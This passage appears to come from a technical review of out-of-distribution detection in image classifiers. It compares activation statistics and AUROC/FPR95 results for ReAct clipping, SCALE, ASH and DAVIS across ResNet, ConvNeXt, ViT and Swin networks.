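
CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in image size, content and number of classes, and the two networks differ in depth, so the comparison does not reveal the cause of the reversal. ImageNet-200, the 200-class subset of ImageNet, narrows the possible causes because it has the same five OOD sets as ImageNet but uses a ResNet-18. In this network, the large activations are on average weaker on OOD images, as on CIFAR-10. The same is true for CIFAR-100, also with a ResNet-18.

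The same five OOD sets have stronger peaks than ID images in one network and weaker peaks in the other, so the OOD images alone can't determine the direction. Guglielmo and Masana conclude that the profile depends more on the model than on the dataset. That seems reasonable, but the ImageNet-200 network has fewer classes as well as fewer layers, and either could matter. A profile for a ResNet-18 trained on all 1,000 classes would separate the effects of class count and depth. They used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to time their method, but they show no profile for it.

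The CIFAR-10 profile also doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' observation, which concerns unit means. The OOD images in the invented four-unit table have both the CIFAR-10 pattern and a larger spread across units. It is still unclear whether real CIFAR networks behave this way, because Sun and colleagues plotted unit means only for ImageNet networks, and *DAVIS* compares CIFAR-10 with Textures without giving the spread or skewness of the unit means.

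### Spread relative to the mean

SCALE's theory requires the mean-to-standard-deviation ratio, μ/σ, to be higher for ID activations than for OOD activations. Guglielmo and Masana tested this on the four main OpenOOD setups and found that it fails in three of them. These are probably CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, because they share the same kind of profile, while on ImageNet the largest activations dominate more on OOD images, as the theory predicts.

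In these three setups, a lower μ/σ for ID images means that their activations have a larger standard deviation relative to their mean. If the ID mean is also at least as high as the OOD mean, the absolute standard deviation must be larger on ID images too. The model in *ReAct* instead assumes that this total spread is larger on OOD images.

The spread across units could still be larger on OOD images if each unit varied less from one OOD image to the next. This happens in the invented table, where the unit means are far more uneven for OOD images than for ID images. SCALE's condition fails in that example because μ/σ is 0.82 for ID images and 1.07 for OOD images.

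If the condition decided whether SCALE works, the method should harm detection in three setups. The AUROC values that Guglielmo and Masana report do not follow this prediction:

| ID data and network | Energy | SCALE | ASH-P | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 85.18% | 89.47% | 89.90% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 81.29% | 80.34% | 80.14% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 90.29% | 88.02% | 87.83% |
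| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 90.42% | 85.44% | 84.33% |

SCALE does harm on CIFAR-10 but helps on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Guglielmo and Masana argue that where the condition fails, deleting small activations should separate the groups better than scaling does for most percentiles. ASH-P, which only deletes activations, beats SCALE on CIFAR-10 but not on the other two ResNet-18 setups.

The choice of percentile is a more likely explanation for the gain than multiplication by itself. The reported SCALE results use the best setting for each network, and the difference in shares is negative for most percentiles but not all. Multiplying every activation by the same large number moves the energy score towards a multiple of the largest logit, which can change how images rank. This effect is too small to explain the gain, because the largest logit alone scores almost the same as energy on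 CIFAR-100 and only 0.3 points higher on ImageNet-200.

### Clipping on the same benchmark

The next table gives AUROC values, also from Guglielmo and Masana, for the energy score with and without ReAct's clipping. The last two columns give the average change, in points, on the near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

| ID data and network | Without clipping | With clipping | Near-OOD change | Far-OOD change |
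|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 89.31% | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 80.52% | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 88.13% | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 87.15% | +1.5 | +4.2 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76% | 84.27% | +0.6 | +12.1 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 69.36% | 77.87% | +6.9 | +9.6 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 59.36% | 80.85% | +12.0 | +27.8 |
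| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 72.35% | 79.12% | +6.9 | +6.7 |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | 78.08% | 83.19% | +2.4 | +6.9 |

(Swin is a transformer that computes attention within local windows of the image.)

Of the four ResNets, only the ResNet-50 clearly benefits from clipping, and it is also the only one with stronger peaks on OOD images than on in-distribution images. This fits the argument that clipping works by limiting such peaks, but the evidence comes from only four networks, three of which share an architecture.

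The drop in AUROC with clipping on CIFAR-10 is too small to show by itself that clipping harms this network. Across the three training runs, the AUROC on a single OOD set has an average standard deviation of 0.99 points without clipping and 1.63 points with it. It is safer to conclude only that clipping doesn't reliably help.

### CIFAR in the original paper

Sun and colleagues did report an improvement on CIFAR-10. With their ResNet-18, clipping lowered average FPR95 from 35.60% to 32.91%, and on CIFAR-100 from 71.93% to 59.61%. The individual OOD sets differ a lot:

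| OOD set | CIFAR-10, no clipping | CIFAR-10, clipping | CIFAR-100, no clipping | CIFAR-100, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 54.41% | 49.77% | 81.74% | 70.81% |
| LSUN, cropped | 10.19% | 16.99% | 34.78% | 39.99% |
| LSUN, shrunken | 23.45% | 17.94% | 73.57% | 54.47% |
| iSUN | 27.52% | 20.84% | 73.36% | 51.89% |
| Textures | 55.23% | 47.96% | 85.87% | 59.15% |
| Places365 | 42.77% | 43.97% | 82.23% | 81.33% |

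Clipping makes FPR95 worse in both networks on cropped LSUN pictures, whether the score is energy, softmax confidence or ODIN, which Liang and colleagues introduced. It improves FPR95 considerably in both networks on scaled-down LSUN pictures, which show the same kinds of scene, so the preparation of the pictures seems to matter more here than their subject.

The shrunken sets deserve less weight, since Zhang and colleagues excluded shrunken LSUN for its obvious artifacts. Without that set and iSUN, whose pictures are also shrunken, the average gain falls from 2.7 to 1.0 points on CIFAR-10 and from 12.3 to a still substantial 8.3 points on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10 on Places365, AUROC rises slightly, from 91.02% to 91.33%, but FPR95 gets worse.

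The two papers' results also differ on individual OOD sets. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, clipping raises AUROC from 91.22% to 92.18% in *ReAct* but lowers it from 91.79% to 89.12% in Guglielmo and Masana's results. When the network is trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on Textures, the gain is 13.0 points in *ReAct* and 1.8 points in theirs. The architecture, training images and OOD set have the same names in both papers, so the direction and size of the effect must also depend on the training procedure or the choice of threshold.

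*DAVIS* has results for more CIFAR networks, averaged over the same six OOD sets that Sun and colleagues used:

| Network | CIFAR-10 AUROC, no clipping | With clipping | CIFAR-100 AUROC, no clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.14% | 95.15% | 83.18% | 87.52% |
| ResNet-34 | 95.29% | 95.37% | 83.64% | 86.64% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 95.50% | 94.43% | 81.14% | 90.16% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 92.65% | 92.71% | 82.77% | 87.90% |
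| DenseNet-101 | 95.42% | 96.59% | 83.29% | 86.74% |

Clipping helps all five networks on CIFAR-100, by between three and nine points. On CIFAR-10 it clearly helps two, leaves two almost unchanged and harms the Wide-ResNet, which gains the most on CIFAR-100. The effect therefore depends on the ID dataset as well as the architecture, although CIFAR-10 scores are also so high without clipping that they have little room to improve.

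### What detection results can say about activations

These tables show how well a score separates two groups of images, so they are only indirect evidence about the mean, variance or skewness of the activations. Direct evidence requires measuring the activations.

An activation's effect on the score depends on the final layer's weights, and the size of a gain depends on the starting point. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, ConvNeXt-B gains 21 points, partly because its energy score starts not far above chance. The ResNet-50 gains 3, but this difference doesn't mean that ConvNeXt-B's activation peaks are seven times as extreme.

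An experiment by Guglielmo and Masana on CIFAR-10 shows the same thing more clearly. OOD images already have weaker peaks than the ID profile in this network, so the downward version of RAS should mostly reduce their smaller activations. As on ImageNet, it brings the mean energy scores closer together, lowering them by 0.63 for ID images and 0.09 for OOD images, but AUROC still rises by 1.53 points. The standard deviation of the scores again falls, from 1.51 to 1.05 for ID images and from 1.69 to 1.42 for OOD images. The AUROC gain alone could wrongly suggest that OOD images had abnormally high activations in this network.

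### Near-OOD images

In seven of the nine networks that Guglielmo and Masana tested, clipping helps less on near-OOD sets than on far-OOD sets. The exceptions are ViT-B/16, where its effect on the two groups is almost equal, and the CIFAR-10 network, where it helps neither group.

With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, clipping raises AUROC by 5.7 points on iNaturalist, but only from 72.08% to 73.03% on SSB-hard and from 79.70% to 81.73% on NINCO. The ranked profiles have stronger peaks on SSB-hard and NINCO too, so such peaks don't guarantee a large gain. With EfficientNet-B0, clipping gains 4.8 points on NINCO but loses 3.5 on SSB-hard, a difference that an average over the two sets can hide.

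*DAVIS* adds ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fool a ResNet-50. Its ResNet-50 results are:

| OOD set | Softmax confidence | Energy | Energy with clipping | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 72.08% | 72.08% | 72.81% | 59.51% |
| NINCO | 79.94% | 79.69% | 80.01% | 76.70% |
| ImageNet-O | 28.62% | 41.79% | 52.41% | 81.19% |

Softmax confidence has an AUROC well below chance on ImageNet-O because the network is usually more confident about these images than about real ImageNet photographs. Clipping high activations raises the energy score's AUROC by more than ten points, by far its largest improvement on a near-OOD set, but only to about chance. A large gain is expected if high activations contribute to overconfidence. The nearest-neighbour score, which measures how far an image's penultimate activations lie from those of ID images, reaches 81.19%, so the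 activations contain information about ImageNet-O that clipping does not recover.

With ConvNeXt-B, *DAVIS* reports an average near-OOD gain of only 0.9 points, from 71.75% to 72.66%. For Swin-B, the paper's rows for softmax confidence and the energy score are identical to two decimals on all three datasets. One row is probably a copying error, so the gain from clipping can't be calculated reliably.

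Results also vary among far-OOD sets. Textures again stands out in Guglielmo and Masana's tests, where a nearest-neighbour score outperforms clipping on it with every ResNet. The AUROC is 93.16% against 89.38% for CIFAR-10, 95.29% against 92.86% for ImageNet-200, and 97.09% against 92.79% for ImageNet. ASH-S, another form of activation shaping, does very well on Textures with the ImageNet ResNet-50, but its AUROC is only 82.26% with the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

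### Familiar classes in unfamiliar pictures

Detection is much harder in the full-spectrum setting, where a detector must also accept covariate-shifted images such as blurred photographs and drawings of familiar classes. With the ImageNet ResNet-50, the energy score's AUROC drops from 84.03% to 66.67%.

Clipping raises the detection score to 73.64%, a gain of 7.0 points, more than twice its gain in the standard setting. The difference suggests that clipping reduces activations less for covariate-shifted images than for OOD images, perhaps because covariate-shifted images activate the network weakly and have fewer peaks to cut. This is a guess, since Guglielmo and Masana report only the detection results. With ImageNet-200 and a ResNet-18, the gain is again much smaller, from 58.96% to 60.86%.

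### Negative activations and layer normalisation

Newer networks differ from the ResNets in ways that change what the statistics mean. EfficientNet-B0 uses SiLU, a smooth replacement for ReLU with a minimum of about −0.28, so its penultimate activations can be only slightly negative. ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 apply layer normalisation just before the final layer. For each image, layer normalisation subtracts the mean activation over units, divides by the standard deviation over units, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each unit. Activations below the image's mean become negative and can fall far below zero.

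The activations 1, 1, 1 and 5 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.73. Layer normalisation turns them into −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, before the learned scale and offset. Doubling the original values would give the same result. Several groups measured a weaker overall response to unfamiliar images in older networks. In networks that apply layer normalisation before the final layer, a weaker response cannot reach that layer as a smaller vector.

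Several other statistics lose their use at this point:

- The single-input spread is 1 for every image, ID or OOD.
- The mean of all activations is 0 on every dataset, so the ratio μ/σ is 0 for both groups and SCALE's condition can't hold.
- Across-unit spread and average within-unit spread add up to 1 on every dataset. If the unit means are more uneven on OOD images, each unit must vary less from image to image.

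These statements are exact only before the learned scale and offset, which can reintroduce differences. Skewness is better preserved, because subtracting a constant from one image's activations and dividing by a positive number does not change it. However, the lower bound of zero that favours a right tail in ResNets is absent, so there is less reason to expect positive skew. The relations hold only approximately in Swin, because it normalises each image position and then averages over positions.

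Negative values also break some methods. ASH-S and SCALE multiply activations by the exponential of a ratio, the sum of all an image's activations divided by the sum of its largest ones. This ratio is always at least 1 in a network with non-negative activations. For the activations 3, 1, −1 and −2, the total is 1 and the two largest values sum to 4, so the ratio is 0.25. Changing −2 to −4 lowers the ratio to −0.25 and the multiplier from 1.28 to 0.78, although the positive activations are just as peaked as before.

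With ViT-B/16, Guglielmo and Masana measured an AUROC of 68.64% for SCALE and 22.68% for ASH-S, compared with 72.35% for the energy score alone. The problem also occurs in networks without layer normalisation, since SCALE lowers EfficientNet-B0's AUROC from 76.76% to 59.05%. The ASH figures need some caution because the paper's main table lists less than 33% for all three versions of ASH on ConvNeXt-T, while its supplement lists 70.86% for ASH.

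Clipping doesn't depend on that ratio, which may be why it still helps, but it too becomes one-sided. An activation of −3 with a weight of −1 and an activation of 3 with a weight of 1 both add 3 to a logit, but ReAct caps only the positive activation. Guglielmo and Masana's profiles for ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 show that ID and OOD images differ strongly in both the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked activations, in opposite directions. Guglielmo and Masana don't report the skewness of unit means for either network.

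### Other explanations for newer networks

*DAVIS* attributes the weak performance of older methods on Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B partly to layer normalisation, citing *ReAct*'s explanation that stored training statistics distort OOD activations. That explanation cannot apply to layer normalisation, which stores no such statistics.

*DAVIS* also suggests that SiLU and GELU, the smooth function in ConvNeXt and most transformers, make ID and OOD activations overlap more than ReLU does. The paper tests the role of the activation function using ResNet-18 networks trained with SiLU, GELU and tanh. On CIFAR-100, its method combined with DICE reduced FPR95 by 24%, 26% and 35% respectively, relative to existing methods.

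The existing methods detected OOD images poorly in the tanh network, even though tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1. If tanh also follows the last convolutional block, no pooled activation can exceed 1, so poor detection doesn't require very large activations. The experiment doesn't show whether a few units still had much higher means than the others within that range.

AdaSCALE, a recent extension of SCALE, changes the image slightly and records how much the largest activations move. As Guglielmo and Masana describe its findings, these activations move far more on OOD images than on ID images. None of the four spreads measures this variation around a single image. One version of AdaSCALE raises AUROC to 84.62% with EfficientNet-B0, 85.79% with ConvNeXt-B and 82.43% with ViT-B/16, well above the energy score in each case. CIFAR-10 is an exception for this method too, with an AUROC of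 86.70% against the energy score's 90.00%.

### Two results for ConvNeXt-B

The largest disagreement between the 2026 papers concerns ConvNeXt-B. Clipping raises average AUROC from 59.36% to 80.85% in the tests by Guglielmo and Masana, but only from 87.33% to 87.50% in *DAVIS*, where FPR95 gets slightly worse. The papers average over different OOD sets, but five sets appear in both:

| OOD set | Guglielmo and Masana, no clipping | With clipping | *DAVIS*, no clipping | With clipping |
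|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 58.18% | 88.18% | 94.09% | 93.56% |
| Textures | 53.51% | 78.26% | 75.63% | 77.30% |
| OpenImage-O | 54.83% | 83.49% | 88.82% | 89.35% |
| SSB-hard | 64.68% | 72.89% | 71.73% | 72.02% |
| NINCO | 65.62% | 81.44% | 82.72% | 83.80% |

The two papers' results differ by at most six points on every set with clipping, but by up to 36 points without it. The choice of OOD sets therefore explains little of the disagreement, which is mainly about how well the original energy score works.

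Different weights could explain the gap. Guglielmo and Masana used torchvision's weights, and another training recipe could give logits that separate OOD images much better. The choice of where to edit the activations cannot explain the gap by itself, because the energy score without clipping requires no edit. The gap could also arise if the code in *DAVIS* calculates logits directly from the pooled maps, as its formula does, and leaves out ConvNeXt's layer normalisation. The energy score would then keep information about overall activation strength that normalisation removes.

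The results for ASH-S also suggest that the two groups edited activations with different distributions. On ConvNeXt-B, ASH-S has an average AUROC of 85.96% in *DAVIS* and 26.86% in Guglielmo and Masana's tests. *DAVIS* reports 16.52% for ASH-S on Swin-B, so the method also fails there on another newer network. Running both sets of code on the same weights would show which difference matters.

Results for other newer networks are more consistent across papers. In *DAVIS*, clipping raises AUROC from 75.60% to 86.03% with EfficientNet-B0 and from 62.45% to 85.45% with Swin-B. Guglielmo and Masana also found clear gains with EfficientNet-B0 and with Swin-T, a smaller version of Swin-B.

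### Measurements by setting

All these measurements come from image classifiers. Sun and colleagues expected later research to extend their work beyond image classification, but the results here can't replace measurements on text, audio or language models, many of which also use layer normalisation. The table lists only activation statistics, not detection results.

| Setting | Statistic | Direction | Source |
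|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | across-unit spread | larger on OOD | Sun and colleagues |
| ImageNet, network with weight normalisation | across-unit spread | larger on OOD | Sun and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | largest activations in one image | stronger on OOD | Guglielmo and Masana |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | largest activations in one image | weaker on OOD | Guglielmo and Masana |
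| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | largest activations in one image | weaker on OOD | Guglielmo and Masana |
| Three of four OpenOOD setups, probably those with ResNet-18 | standard deviation relative to mean | larger on ID | Guglielmo and Masana |
| CIFAR-10 and Textures, ResNet-18 | unit mean, unit by unit | higher on ID in most units | *DAVIS* |
| ImageNet and Textures, EfficientNet-B0 | channel mean | little separation | *DAVIS* |
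| ImageNet and Textures, EfficientNet-B0 | spatial spread and maximum | clear separation, higher on ID | *DAVIS* |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 | highest and lowest activations in one image | strong differences, in opposite directions | Guglielmo and Masana |
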